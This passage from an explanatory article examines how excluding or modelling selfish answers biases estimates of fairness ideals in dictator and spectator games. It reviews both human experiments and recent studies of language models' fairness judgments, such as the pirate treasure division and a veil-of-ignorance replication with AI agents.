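The size of the bias also depends on the exchange rate. If guilt were spread evenly from 0 to 1, its true average would be 0.5. In a game where units trade one for one, exclusion would remove everyone below 0.5 and raise the estimate to 0.75. In a game where the recipient gets three units for each unit passed, exclusion would remove only people below 0.25, and the estimate would be 0.625. Two teams could therefore study the same population and report different levels of guilt because they used different exchange rates.

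Even these estimates assume that researchers can measure guilt among the people who share. In the linear model, an even split shows only that guilt is at least one half, so researchers can't distinguish 0.55 from 0.95 with a single game.

### Keeping every answer

Keeping all the answers avoids selection bias, but the estimate can still mislead if the analysis assumes one kind of chooser gave every answer. In the 100 runs, the model passed 26.25 units on average, which would leave it with 73.75 units and give the recipient 78.75. A single utility function fitted to this average would describe a chooser who wants nearly equal payoffs, although the model chose something else in 55 of the runs.

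Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006) had the same participants play four games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, and found a similar gap between averages and individuals. Inequality aversion predicted the group's behaviour to some extent, but it predicted individual behaviour less well.

Sorting answers by the nearest fairness ideal can be worse than excluding the selfish ones. In the constructed case, a player who produced 800 and keeps more than 650 is closer to the libertarian division than to the egalitarian one. Three quarters of the egalitarians who produced 800 keep more than 650, because self-interest leads them to take more than they think is fair. Researchers who ignored self-interest would therefore count only 12.5% of high contributors as egalitarian. Among low contributors, they would mistake most libertarians for egalitarians and report that 87.5% are egalitarian.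 Researchers need to keep the selfish answers and account for the self-interest in them.

### Bounds

The most cautious method is to report the full range of true shares that the missing information allows. The egalitarian share among the dropped answers, D, can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the true share is between (1 − e)K and (1 − e)K + e. In the 100 runs, this range is 45% to 85% for equality and 15% to 55% for the largest total. Equality could therefore be the less common ideal, even though it looks three times as common as the largest total after exclusion.

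These bounds assume only that each selfish answer has a single ideal behind it and that the other answers reveal theirs. The range is always as wide as the fraction of answers excluded, and sampling error widens it further. Bounds from Cappelen and colleagues' data would be at least 31 percentage points wide, because 31% of proposals left the other player with nothing.

Assigning positions at random can narrow the range. If chance decides who contributes 800 and who contributes 200, egalitarian ideals should be equally common in both groups. In the constructed case, the bounds on the share with egalitarian ideals are 41.7% to 83.3% for high contributors and 41.7% to 50% for low contributors. The true share must lie within both ranges, so it is between 41.7% and 50%. The estimate after exclusion, 55.6%, is outside this range. In a study of a language model, researchers can assign the position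 in the prompt.

This narrower range depends on people holding the same ideal in either position. Cappelen and colleagues looked for signs that participants picked whichever ideal suited them. Where the ideals could disagree, picking the most favorable one would have justified keeping 59.3% of the pool on average, instead of 50%. Participants kept 73% in those situations and 71% in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test could miss some opportunism, because participants who already took everything could not take more.

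### Selection models

A selection model has one equation for whether a respondent shares anything and another for the fairness ideal behind the choice or the amount shared. It allows the unobserved causes of the two outcomes to be correlated. If respondents who are unusually likely to share also tend to be egalitarian, the model estimates that correlation and corrects for it. A two-step model that ignores the correlation would leave the bias in place.

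To estimate the link convincingly, researchers need something that changes how often respondents share without changing what they consider fair. Suppose they randomly vary the amount of money at stake. With the larger stake, a model keeps everything in 40 of 100 runs, and 45 of the other 60 are egalitarian. With the smaller stake, it keeps everything in 10 of 100 runs, and 63 of the other 90 are egalitarian. If the stake doesn't affect the model's ideals, the true egalitarian share is between 63% and 73%, which is narrower than the range of 45% to 85% from the larger stake alone.

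Researchers can calculate those bounds without a selection model. A selection model gives a single estimate for the ideals behind the 10 remaining runs, usually by assuming that the unobserved causes follow a bell-shaped distribution. Without something like the random stake, the correction depends entirely on that assumption. Even the stake is imperfect, since a respondent might sincerely think that large sums should be divided differently from small ones.

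### Censored regression

Another approach treats a decision to keep everything as a lower bound on the amount desired. An egalitarian with a self-interest term of 0.55 would like 1,050 from a pool of 1,000, but can take only 1,000. For that answer, a censored regression uses the probability that the desired amount was 1,000 or more, whereas an ordinary regression treats 1,000 as the exact amount desired.

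In the constructed case, libertarians who produced 800 have a true average self-interest term of 0.30. Dropping the selfish answers lowers the estimate to 0.10, and keeping them but treating 1,000 as the exact amount those players wanted lowers it to 0.17. A censored regression can recover 0.30, provided it uses the right ideal for each player and the right shape for the distribution of self-interest. The data don't directly show how far beyond 1,000 players would have gone.

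Conte and Moffatt (2010), in *The Econometric Modelling of Social Preferences*, applied this approach to Cappelen and colleagues' data, where players kept everything in 58 of 190 proposals. They compared the original model with four alternatives that treat those proposals as censored. All five models use the same three ideals, but they differ in how they explain variation in the choices:

| Source of variation | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Matches share of even splits | Matches share keeping everything |
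|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the score of each option (original model) | 43.5% | 38.1% | 18.4% | Yes | No |
| Errors around the best amount | 51.6% | 46.0% | 2.4% | No | Yes |
| The same errors, plus a chance of following the ideal exactly | 50.8% | 28.5% | 20.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Selfishness that changes with each decision | 44.1% | 29.3% | 26.6% | No | Yes |
| The same, but with players counting out 50-kroner notes | 47.8% | 18.1% | 34.1% | Yes | Yes |

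The five estimates of the libertarian share range from 2.4% to 34.1%. Each has a standard error of about 7 to 9 points, but all five come from essentially the same choices, so differences in who took part can't explain the range. The estimated strict egalitarian share varies much less.

Conte and Moffatt tested the models by simulating 10,000 data sets from each and comparing them with the real one. In more than 99% of the simulations from the original model, fewer players kept everything than in the experiment. Only the third and fifth models in the table reproduced both peaks in the data. These two models give different answers about whether liberal egalitarians or libertarians are more common, so reproducing the peaks is not enough to show which group is larger.

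The last two models assume that a player never keeps less than their ideal prescribes and never changes ideals between games. Conte and Moffatt also excluded two of the 96 participants because no single ideal could explain their choices under those assumptions. Excluding two people makes little difference here, but the same rule could remove many answers from a language model that answers inconsistently.

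### Mixture models

A mixture model assumes that the respondents belong to several types and estimates each type's share. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), an experiment on cooperation, uses the standard form. Each type has a share π, and the shares add up to one. The probability of one person's choices is the average of their probabilities under each type, weighted by the shares:

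P(choices) = π₁P₁(choices) + π₂P₂(choices) + …

The researchers then find the shares and parameters that make everyone's observed choices most probable. They also include a tremble, an allowance for random errors, so that one slip does not rule out an otherwise good match.

Adding a self-interested type to a mixture model accounts for the selfish answers without distorting the estimates for the other types, and researchers do not have to decide in advance which answers to discard. But the model does not by itself reveal the selfish type's ideals, because that type's utility is just its own payoff, so its choices cannot show whether it regards equality, effort or anything else as right.

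If researchers treated each of the 100 runs as a separate respondent, a simple mixture model would estimate that 40% are selfish, 45% are egalitarian and 15% favour the largest total. The 45% is the share of runs in which the AI system acted on equality. Leaving out the selfish type and rescaling the other two shares to 100% would raise the egalitarian share to 75%, the same estimate as excluding the selfish answers.

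Cappelen and colleagues' model is also a mixture, but it has no selfish type. Every player holds one of the three ideals, including those who keep everything. Cappelen and colleagues assign ideals to these selfish players by assuming that the weight people place on fairness follows the same distribution whatever their ideal. Suppose a population is half strict egalitarian and half libertarian, as in the constructed case. Under the published estimates, and again ignoring noise, a player who produced 800 and keeps everything has a 57% chance of being libertarian, only slightly above the 50% share in the population. If libertarians cared less about acting fairly than egalitarians did, the model would underestimate how many libertarians there are.

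Researchers can use a fitted mixture model to calculate the probability that each respondent belongs to each type. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), which fits a model with two types, suggests two checks. Most of these probabilities should be close to 0 or 1, and the share of people assigned to each type should be close to the model's estimate. The original model of Cappelen and colleagues' data does poorly on the first check, as Conte and Moffatt found that it could not place anyone clearly in one type. Their two preferred models did better but still left many participants unclassified, perhaps because nearly everyone made only two decisions. Even then, the estimated population shares can be sound if the model is right.

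Passing these checks doesn't reveal what a selfish respondent thinks is fair. A 99% probability of belonging to the selfish type is strong evidence only about what someone will do in similar games. The classification may even mispredict what they do in other games. A mixture model fitted only to dictator games could not separate people who care only about money from the ungenerous type that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimate, whose members would reject low ultimatum offers.

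A selfish type also can't account for respondents who are selfish only some of the time. Conte and Moffatt make this point about people who act fairly in one game and keep everything in another. The problem is greater for a language model that gives both kinds of answer to the same prompt. Researchers would have to assign types to individual runs, and the estimated share of each type would then describe how often the model behaves that way.

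### Asking the same respondent as a spectator

Researchers can also give the same respondent the spectator task, which can reveal a fairness ideal that self-interest hid in the dictator game. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* supports this design by arguing that separating self-interest from fairness in games with a personal stake requires strong assumptions about the form of the utility function.

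If the same people play both roles, researchers can estimate D directly from the spectator choices of those who kept everything as dictators. Even without matching individuals, the bias formula gives an average for the missing group. Suppose the model in the 100-run example chose equality in 60% of its runs as a spectator. Sharing runs with an egalitarian choice account for 45 of those 60 percentage points, so the 40 selfish runs must account for the other 15, which implies that D is 15/40, or 37.5%.

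The calculation assumes that the respondent applies the same ideal in both roles, which may not be true. Someone may believe that workers should keep what they earn, but abandon that principle when following it would cost them money. The standard criticism of surveys also applies, since spectators lose no money by following their principles. Cappelen and colleagues found evidence that people rarely switch ideals opportunistically, but their players always had a stake, so the evidence doesn't show whether spectators and dictators use the same ideals.

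Some answers may also fit no known ideal even when participants have no stake in the outcome. In the study of MBA students, 9.9% were egalitarian, 23.2% libertarian and 22.6% meritocratic, while 44.3% fitted none of the three. Many in the last group redistributed more when luck had decided the earnings, but still let the lucky worker keep more. If the researchers had dropped everyone they could not classify, libertarians would have appeared to make up 42% of the students. The bias formula applies to that exclusion as well.

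It is also difficult to match a language model's answers from the two roles. Separate runs can show how often the model chooses each ideal as a spectator, but no individual persists after a selfish run for researchers to question again. Researchers can put both tasks in one conversation, but the model can then see its first answer and may give a second answer that is consistent with it. Randomising the order of the tasks would help detect this effect, as would comparing the spectator answers with those from separate runs.

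## How experiments with people treat selfish participants

Researchers who test AI systems take most of their methods and benchmarks from experiments with people. Few of those experiments exclude selfish participants entirely. More often, researchers leave them out of one calculation or redesign the game so that participants can't gain from their own choices.

### Estimating ideals and self-interest together

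Cappelen and colleagues kept all 96 students in the analysis, including those who offered nothing. They jointly estimated the strength of self-interest and the share of students who held each fairness ideal. Their estimates were 39.7% strict egalitarians, 43.4% liberal egalitarians and 16.8% libertarians. Conte and Moffatt give 43.5%, 38.1% and 18.4% for the same model, which reverses the order of the two larger groups. The standard errors, at 7 to 9 points, are too large to tell which of the two is bigger.

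The shares also depend on the model's assumption that the most selfish students, about 35% of the total, hold the same mix of ideals as everyone else. Without that assumption, strict egalitarians could make up 26% to 61% of participants, liberal egalitarians 28% to 63%, and libertarians 11% to 46%, so libertarians could be the largest group instead of the smallest.

Those are extreme cases, but the assumed form of the errors also affects the estimates. In Conte and Moffatt's comparison, changing it moved the libertarian share far more than the strict egalitarian share, which stayed close to half. So the safest conclusion is that roughly half of these students thought the division should depend in some way on what each player had invested or produced. How that half splits between liberal egalitarians and libertarians depends heavily on the formula.

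### Efficiency or selfishness

In 2015, Raymond Fisman and colleagues published estimates of the CES parameters for students at Yale Law School and for a sample of the general population. They varied the price of giving in dictator games to estimate ρ, the trade-off between equality and efficiency.

*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* argues that the estimate of ρ partly measures self-interest when α, the weight on the chooser's own payoff, is high. A dictator with a high α is usually ahead of the recipient, so ρ captures how readily the dictator accepts a larger lead, to their own benefit, when the price of giving rises.

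Suppose a dictator with 100 units has α = 0.75 and ρ = 0.5. When the recipient gets one unit for each unit passed, the dictator passes 10. When the recipient gets only half a unit, the formula predicts a gift of about 5. If the dictator instead uses the waste as an excuse to pass only 2, researchers who fit the formula to both gifts get ρ = 0.71 and α = 0.65. The excuse makes the dictator look more concerned about efficiency and less selfish.

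This problem could affect most of the Yale sample. About 78% of the students had an α above 0.6, and only 30 of the 208 were between 0.45 and 0.55, the range that Fisman and colleagues call fair-minded. Restricting the analysis to fair-minded participants changes the median ρ in both samples:

| Dictators | Median ρ, everyone | Median ρ, fair-minded only |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Law students | 0.699 (208 people) | 0.533 (30 people) |
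| General population | 0.034 (717 people) | 0.276 (227 people) |

The restriction lowers the estimate for the law students and raises it for the general population, so the apparent gap in concern for efficiency shrinks by more than half, from 0.67 to 0.26. The law students still appear more efficiency-minded. But the restriction is itself a severe exclusion, and the new estimate doesn't measure how the other 178 students would trade equality against efficiency if their own money were not involved.

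The MBA study obtained a comparable ρ from spectators. In one of its conditions, each dollar that a spectator took from the better-paid worker gave the other worker only 50 cents. With equal weights on the two workers, the formula becomes:

ρ = 1 − ln 2 / ln(winner's payoff / loser's payoff)

The median for the MBA students was 0.500, which means leaving the winner with $4 and the loser with $1. This is close to the median of 0.533 for fair-minded law students, and it also did not differ significantly from the median of 0.699 for all law students. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* concludes that the two elite groups have similar preferences.

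The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Spectators chose in steps of 50 cents, and one step either way would have moved the median to 0.33 or 0.61. The two methods also give very different results for the general public. Fair-minded dictators had a median of 0.276, but the median spectator in Almås and colleagues' US sample equalised the payoffs completely despite the cost. The researchers in the MBA study code that choice as −20, the lowest value on their scale.

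In the spectator design, someone who takes nothing from the winner gets ρ = 1, the value for a person who cares only about the total. But a libertarian would also take nothing, even if redistribution were free. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing spectators' choices when redistribution is free and when it is costly.

### What the MBA students chose as spectators

The MBA study makes this comparison. The researchers recruited 880 online workers for a five-minute encryption task, paired them, and gave $6 to the winner of each pair and nothing to the loser. Then 271 MBA students at Cornell University each decided how much money to move from winner to loser in three pairs, one for each condition Almås and colleagues had used: luck (here a coin flip), performance, and luck with costly redistribution.

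When luck determined the earnings, the students' first choices produced an average Gini coefficient of 0.425, equivalent to a split of about $4.28 and $1.72. The average across four representative US samples was 0.292. When performance determined the earnings, the students' average was 0.609, compared with 0.571 in the representative samples. The students accepted more inequality than the public in both cases, but the difference was much larger when the inequality was due to luck.

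The MBA students' response to the cost of redistribution stood out more. Making redistribution wasteful raised the Gini coefficient of their allocations by 0.211. In the US sample of Almås and colleagues, the same change raised it by only 0.011, which was not statistically significant, although it rose by 0.174 among respondents with household incomes above $100,000. In a second group, of 167 undergraduate business students at Cornell, it rose by 0.198, almost as much as among the MBA students. Since none of these choices affected the spectators' own pay, a wish to keep money cannot explain the difference.

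Early dropouts were another possible source of selection. Of 338 students who started the experiment, 67 left before they reached the first decision, and the researchers excluded them. These students had not yet seen a choice, so their exclusion can't have been based on their answers, unlike the exclusion of selfish answers. It could still bias the estimates if students who left for recruiting calls had different views from those who stayed.

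The researchers also repeated the analysis without various groups, such as students who failed an attention check. One of these repeat analyses drops everyone who redistributed more when redistribution was costly, because they may have misunderstood the task, and leaves 225 students. Since it removes only people who responded in the unexpected direction, it tends to make the remaining sample look more sensitive to cost. It could even remove consistent egalitarians if the researchers counted the amount taken from the winner, because an equal split requires taking $3 when redistribution is free and $4 when half of the money taken is lost.

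Among the students, 44.3% fitted none of the three standard types, more than twice the 19% in the representative US samples. That figure comes from comparing different students, using only each student's first choice. When the researchers used each student's choices in both the luck and performance conditions, 49.4% fitted no type, and the libertarian share fell from 23.2% to 15.3%. Overall, the shares from the two methods were not significantly different.

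The researchers call about two fifths of the students without a type "moderates". A typical moderate moved $1 or $2 to the loser after a coin flip and nothing after a contest of skill. Moderates left more inequality than meritocrats, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.624 compared with 0.367. Analysts who kept only students with a recognised ideal would therefore keep the meritocrats but exclude the moderates, even though the moderates have a fairly clear view.

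### Are spectators' choices cheap talk?

Spectators give up nothing, so critics can dismiss their choices as cheap talk. Cappelen and colleagues raised this concern about experiments in which participants have no personal stake.

One reply is that spectators' choices have real consequences for other people. In the MBA study, the researchers carried out one randomly selected decision from each spectator, and the workers received an average bonus of $2.86 on top of a fixed fee of $1.50, so a careless spectator could cost a worker several dollars. These stakes give spectators a reason to take the decision seriously, but they don't show that spectators would choose the same division if they had to pay for it.

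Some evidence also suggests that the choices reflect real opinions. Many of the MBA students let the lucky worker keep more of the money after a coin flip, whereas we might expect nearly all spectators to split it evenly if they mainly wanted to look generous. Students who fitted no standard type spent as long on their decisions as the others and passed the attention check at the same rate. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* also cites Harrs and Sterba's finding that people's fairness types are stable over time and predict their support for redistribution.

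None of this evidence tests whether a person would follow the same ideal when it costs them money. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because spectators and dictators in the general population disagreed. People may insist on equality more readily when someone else pays for it, although the two samples also faced different tasks.

The objection is therefore strongest when researchers use spectator choices to predict how people will treat their own money, and much weaker when they want to know what people consider fair. A personal cost makes it harder to infer people's fairness ideals from their choices.

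### Scoring equality only among prosocial people

Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for the weight people give to their own and others' payoffs. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a slider task that places everyone, including selfish people, on a single scale. In each of six items, respondents choose from a range of payoffs for themselves and another person. In one item, the range runs from 100 for the respondent and 50 for the other person to 50 for the respondent and 100 for the other.

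Researchers average the two people's payoffs over the six items and convert the averages to an angle:

angle = arctan[(other's average − 50) / (own average − 50)]

A larger angle means more concern for the other person. Murphy and colleagues worked out the angles that perfectly consistent choosers would produce, and placed the boundaries between categories halfway between neighbouring types:

| Category | Range of angles | Perfectly consistent chooser |
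|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | 61.39° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.48° for equality, 37.09° to 52.91° for the largest total |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | −16.26° |

The scores are quite stable. Of 46 people who took the test twice, a week apart, 89% stayed in the same category, and the correlation between their two angles was 0.915. But the angle can't distinguish a wish for equality from a wish for the largest total, since both can produce 37.48°.

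Nine additional items separate the motive to equalise payoffs from the motive to maximise their total. In each item, an equal division lies inside the range of options, and the largest total, if the total varies, is at one end. Murphy and colleagues measure how far each respondent's choices are from equality and from the largest total, then divide the first distance by the sum of the two. The index is 0 for someone who always chooses equality and 1 for someone who always maximises the total.

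The researchers computed this index only for 79 people who made consistently prosocial choices, from two studies with 56 and 100 participants. The test therefore measures how selfish the remaining participants were, but not whether they thought equality or the largest total was better. Researchers who reported the prosocial results as the values of the whole sample would be making the same inference as analysts who drop selfish answers.

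Even the result for the 79 is uncertain. The 2011 preprint reports that 54% of them were closer to equality, but its median of 0.571 would put more than half closer to the largest total, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. It is clearer that the group was mixed, with 29% at or near the largest-total end of the scale.

Computing the index for everyone would not solve the problem. Someone who always takes the largest payoff for themselves also produces the largest total in three of the nine items and the smallest in another three. In the remaining three, the total is fixed. If we measure distances as a fraction of each item's range and leave out the fixed-total items when measuring distance from the largest total, both average distances are 0.5. The index is then 0.5 too, the same as for someone who cares equally about equality and the total.

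One of the six main items shows how selfish people treat others when their own payoff is fixed. The respondent receives 85 whatever they choose, and can give the other person anything from 15 to 85. The most common angle in the sample was 7.82°, the score of someone who takes the most in the other five items but gives the full 85 in this one. Many people who put their own payoff first were apparently happy to help when doing so didn't reduce it.

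Because 85 each is both the equal division and the largest total, choosing it doesn't show which of the two a respondent wanted. If the other person's payoff could go up to 120, someone who wanted equality would choose 85 and someone who wanted the largest total would choose 120. An item like that would let selfish respondents show which they prefer without giving up any money.

### Leaving out people with negative weights

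Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, excluded a different group. They studied 73 people who chose repeatedly between two allocations, each giving the chooser and another player payoffs from 1 to 5. They estimated separate weights for the chooser's own payoff, the other player's payoff, envy and guilt. The payoffs varied widely, which helps separate concern for others from dislike of inequality.

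A third of the choosers had a negative weight on the other player's payoff, as though they wanted the other player to do badly. By another estimate, 11% had a negative weight on their own payoff. Stanley and colleagues excluded both groups before comparing the two weights. Among the remaining 30 people, the average ratio of the weight on their own payoff to the weight on the other player's was 8.97. Stanley and colleagues conclude that people value their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's.

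That number depends on both the exclusion and the method of averaging. The published averages imply quite different ratios:

| Calculation | People included | Own weight relative to the other player's |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the average weights | 73 | 14.5 |
| Average of each person's ratio | 30 | 9.0 |
| Ratio implied by the average share of weight on own payoff | 30 | 3.1 |

The last two rows describe the same 30 people. On average, they put 75.5% of their combined weight on their own payoff, which implies a ratio of about 3 to 1. The average of their individual ratios is much higher because a few people who put a tiny weight on the other player can have enormous ratios. A purely selfish person has no finite ratio, so the average of the ratios can't include them.

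The exclusion also guarantees part of the conclusion. Stanley and colleagues say that the typical chooser still placed positive weight on the stranger's payoff once they set aside the antisocial minority. But they had removed everyone with a negative weight, so the average was almost certain to be positive. In the full sample, the average weight was 0.047, with a standard error of about 0.03, so it was not clearly different from zero.

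Some of the negative weights may also be estimation errors. If many people's true weight is close to zero, some estimates will be slightly too high and others slightly too low. Dropping the negative estimates removes many of the low errors but keeps the high ones, which makes people look kinder than they are. Other negative weights may reflect strategy, since participants expected to meet the same players again and could have made harmful choices to punish them. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it doesn't easily explain choices that lowered the chooser's own payoff.

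The reported exclusions don't fully explain the size of the final group either. At most 33 people could have had one of the two negative weights, so at least 40 should have remained for the comparison, but the published average includes only 30.

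## What AI systems say is fair

Researchers can avoid most selfish answers by asking a model what is fair instead of offering it money, but the replies can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) therefore gave models hypothetical scenarios rather than questionnaires designed for people. More recent studies have asked models whether a share is acceptable, which principle should govern incomes, and how much they agree with moral statements.

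### Is this share acceptable?

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, told each model that it was one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure. In the prompt, they listed what each item was worth to the model and which items it received, then asked, "Do you find your share acceptable?" In one example, the treasure is worth $241 to the model. It receives a jacket and a rum barrel, together worth $58, and the other pirates' bundles are worth $17, $73 and $93 to it.

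A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's bundle above their own. The example is not envy-free, because the model values the $93 bundle above its own. A division is proportional if each of the four recipients values their own bundle at a quarter of the total or more. The example is not proportional either, because $58 is just short of the required $60.25.

When items can't be divided, often no allocation meets either standard, so economists also use weaker ones. Envy-freeness up to one item requires that any envy disappear when one item is removed from the envied bundle. The $93 bundle is worth only $53 without its $40 diamond, so the model's share meets this standard. Proportionality up to one item requires that adding one item would bring the share up to a quarter of the total value. The maximin share is the most a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the items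 into four bundles and taking the least valuable one.

The human answers came from 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, who judged ten divisions each in 2024. Han and colleagues ran each model 150 times, matching each run to one person and asking the same ten questions in the same order. This produced 1,500 answers per model, but not 150 independent respondents, especially as the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. The table shows how often people and the seven main models judged a share fair:

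| Respondent | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Envy-free up to one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 64% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 7% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94–95% | 53% | 10–11% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 4% |

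People and models rank the standards similarly, with envy-free divisions first, proportional ones second and the weaker standards last. But most models are stricter than people. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of them, accepted every envy-free share and almost none that met only a weaker standard. DeepSeek-70B answered much as people did.

These percentages combine answers to two different questions. Two of the five versions of the task asked whether the model wanted to keep its treasure or swap with another pirate, and Han and colleagues counted keeping it as a judgment that the share was fair. When respondents could see all four bundles, people called their share acceptable 73% of the time but kept it only 31% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra called its share acceptable 30% of the time and kept it 26% of the time. The higher bar therefore appears mainly in the question about acceptability. When offered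 a swap, six of the seven models kept their share about as often as people did, and DeepSeek-R1 kept it more often, at 46%.

The swap question also can't distinguish a belief in envy-freeness from self-interest. A pirate who only wants the most valuable bundle will keep their own unless another is worth more to them, and a pirate who believes in envy-freeness will do the same. The acceptability question avoids this problem because the model gains nothing by answering "no". GPT-5.6 Terra accepted only two of 300 maximin shares. Self-interested swapping can't explain this strictness, because 180 of the 300 questions were about acceptability.

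However, a share can be acceptable to the person who receives it without being fair to everyone else. When the prompt showed only the model's own bundle, most models nearly always accepted shares worth at least half of the treasure, as did people. In one variant, Han and colleagues added a sentence telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a generous person who cared about others. Its acceptance of these large shares fell from 100% to 37%, while its acceptance of maximin shares rose from 0% to 35%. After this change, the model's responses seem to have depended on more than whether its own share was large enough.

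The models' written reasoning also changed with the question. Han and colleagues used another model to label 4,500 answers from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. When the prompt showed only the model's own bundle, the reasoning was usually about whether the share reached a quarter of the total. When the prompt offered a swap, the reasoning was usually only about the model's own payoff, unless the division was envy-free. A second model's labels largely matched the first's, though both models could misread the reasoning in the same way.

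### Selfish, Pareto and selfless swaps

One version of the swap question also stated what the bundles were worth to the other pirates, so the model could see who would gain from each trade. Han and colleagues call a swap selfish if only the chooser gains, Pareto if both sides end up at least as well off, and selfless if the other pirate gains at the chooser's expense. The table shows how often respondents made each kind of swap when it was available:

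| Respondent | Selfish | Pareto | Selfless |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 48% | 17% |
| Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra (each) | 99% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 80% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 85% | 0% |

Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra all made selfish swaps significantly more often than people did, although the paper's text mentions only the first three. People also took most of the selfish swaps they were offered.

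Pareto swaps are weak evidence of concern for others, because a self-interested chooser would usually want them too. DeepSeek-R1's choices are better evidence, because it made most of the available Pareto swaps but only about a third of the selfish ones, which suggests that it gave some weight to the other pirate's loss. If analysts dropped GPT-5.6 Terra's selfish swaps, the model would look cooperative, because the remaining responses would mostly be trades that helped both sides and cases where it kept a bundle it had no reason to give up.

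Judging by the percentages, 187 questions offered a selfish swap, but perhaps only about 40 offered each of the other kinds. The 17% figure for selfless swaps could therefore come from just seven human choices. Han and colleagues see these choices as consistent with concern for others, but someone who misread the numbers could make the same swap.

### Choosing a principle behind a veil of ignorance

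John Rawls argued that people should choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in society. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer turned this idea into an experiment with 34 groups of five students, described in their 1992 book *Choosing Justice*. The groups chose among four principles for distributing income:

- maximise the lowest income;
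- maximise the average income;
- maximise the average, subject to a guaranteed minimum (a floor);
- maximise the average, subject to a limit on the gap between rich and poor.

The students first ranked the principles, saw what each implied for five income classes, and ranked them again. In each of four practice rounds, they then chose a principle, a random draw placed them in an income class, and they received one dollar for every $10,000 of the resulting income. After a third ranking, each group discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one that would determine a larger payment. If a group failed to agree, a random draw decided the payoffs. The students then gave a final ranking.

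Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the procedure with groups of AI agents. The prompts told the agents to behave like college students. They spoke in turn for up to ten rounds by default and voted by secret ballot, and their earnings existed only as a balance in the prompt. The main test used three Gemini 2.5 models, and two further tests used different sets of models:

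| Group's choice | Students | Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen | gpt-oss and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average with a floor | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Deck and colleagues emphasise that the Gemini groups converged on the students' favourite principle more strongly than the students did, but the counts only weakly support this. An exact test comparing the Gemini groups (29 of 33) with the students (23 of 34) gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance.

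The differences between models are much clearer. None of the Gemini groups chose to maximise the lowest income, but 14 of the 33 groups using Chinese models did. Each set pools three models and the published counts don't separate them, so this doesn't show that the models' country of origin caused the difference.

Language is the only aspect of the agents' personas that Deck and colleagues report varying. Of 34 groups in each language, 30 chose the principle of the highest average with a floor in English, 27 in Mandarin and 17 in Spanish. Most of the other Spanish groups failed to agree. Excluding all groups that failed to agree would raise support for this principle in Spanish from 50% to 89% and remove most of the gap between the languages.

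It is also unclear whether these choices reflect fairness. Behind the veil, an agent that cares only about its own payoff but dislikes risk would want a floor as insurance against landing in the poorest class, so self-interest and concern for the poor can lead to the same vote. The agents may also have learned the results of this well-known experiment from their training data.

### Are the answers consistent?

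If a model's stated principles guide its answers, those answers should remain compatible when the available options change. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) tested this with 39 models in October 2024. The models rated their agreement with five moral statements from 0 to 5, including one that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly. None of the statements was about dividing goods, but the method could be applied to fairness.

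Each model first answered freely. In each of the next 160 rounds, it chose one option from a menu of 100, where each option was a complete set of five answers. The menus forced the model to make trade-offs. In one round, for example, every option satisfied this equation, where a to e are the answers to the five statements:

2a + b + c + d + e = 12

To agree one point more with the first statement, a model therefore had to give up two points of agreement with other statements. Other rounds applied this two-for-one trade-off to a different statement, or counted some answers down from 5, so that models also had to trade agreement against disagreement.

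Seror then calculated each model's score on the consistency index used for budget choices (the CCEI) and compared it with the scores of 1,000 simulated respondents who chose at random from the same menus. A model passed if no more than 5% of the simulated respondents scored at least as high. Seven of the 39 models passed, including GPT-4 (the January 2024 preview), Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. If every model had chosen at random, we would expect about two to pass, so some models probably had systematic preferences. But the test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choosers at the 5% level.

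The lowest score among the seven models that passed was 0.333, far below the 0.95 that Andreoni and Miller treated as acceptable for people. Seror points out that a random menu may leave out the answer a consistent model would have chosen, which lowers the score. The test has one advantage over the usual consistency check, which a player can pass by always keeping everything. Several models always picked "Option 1", but the options changed randomly each round, so their choices counted as random in the test.

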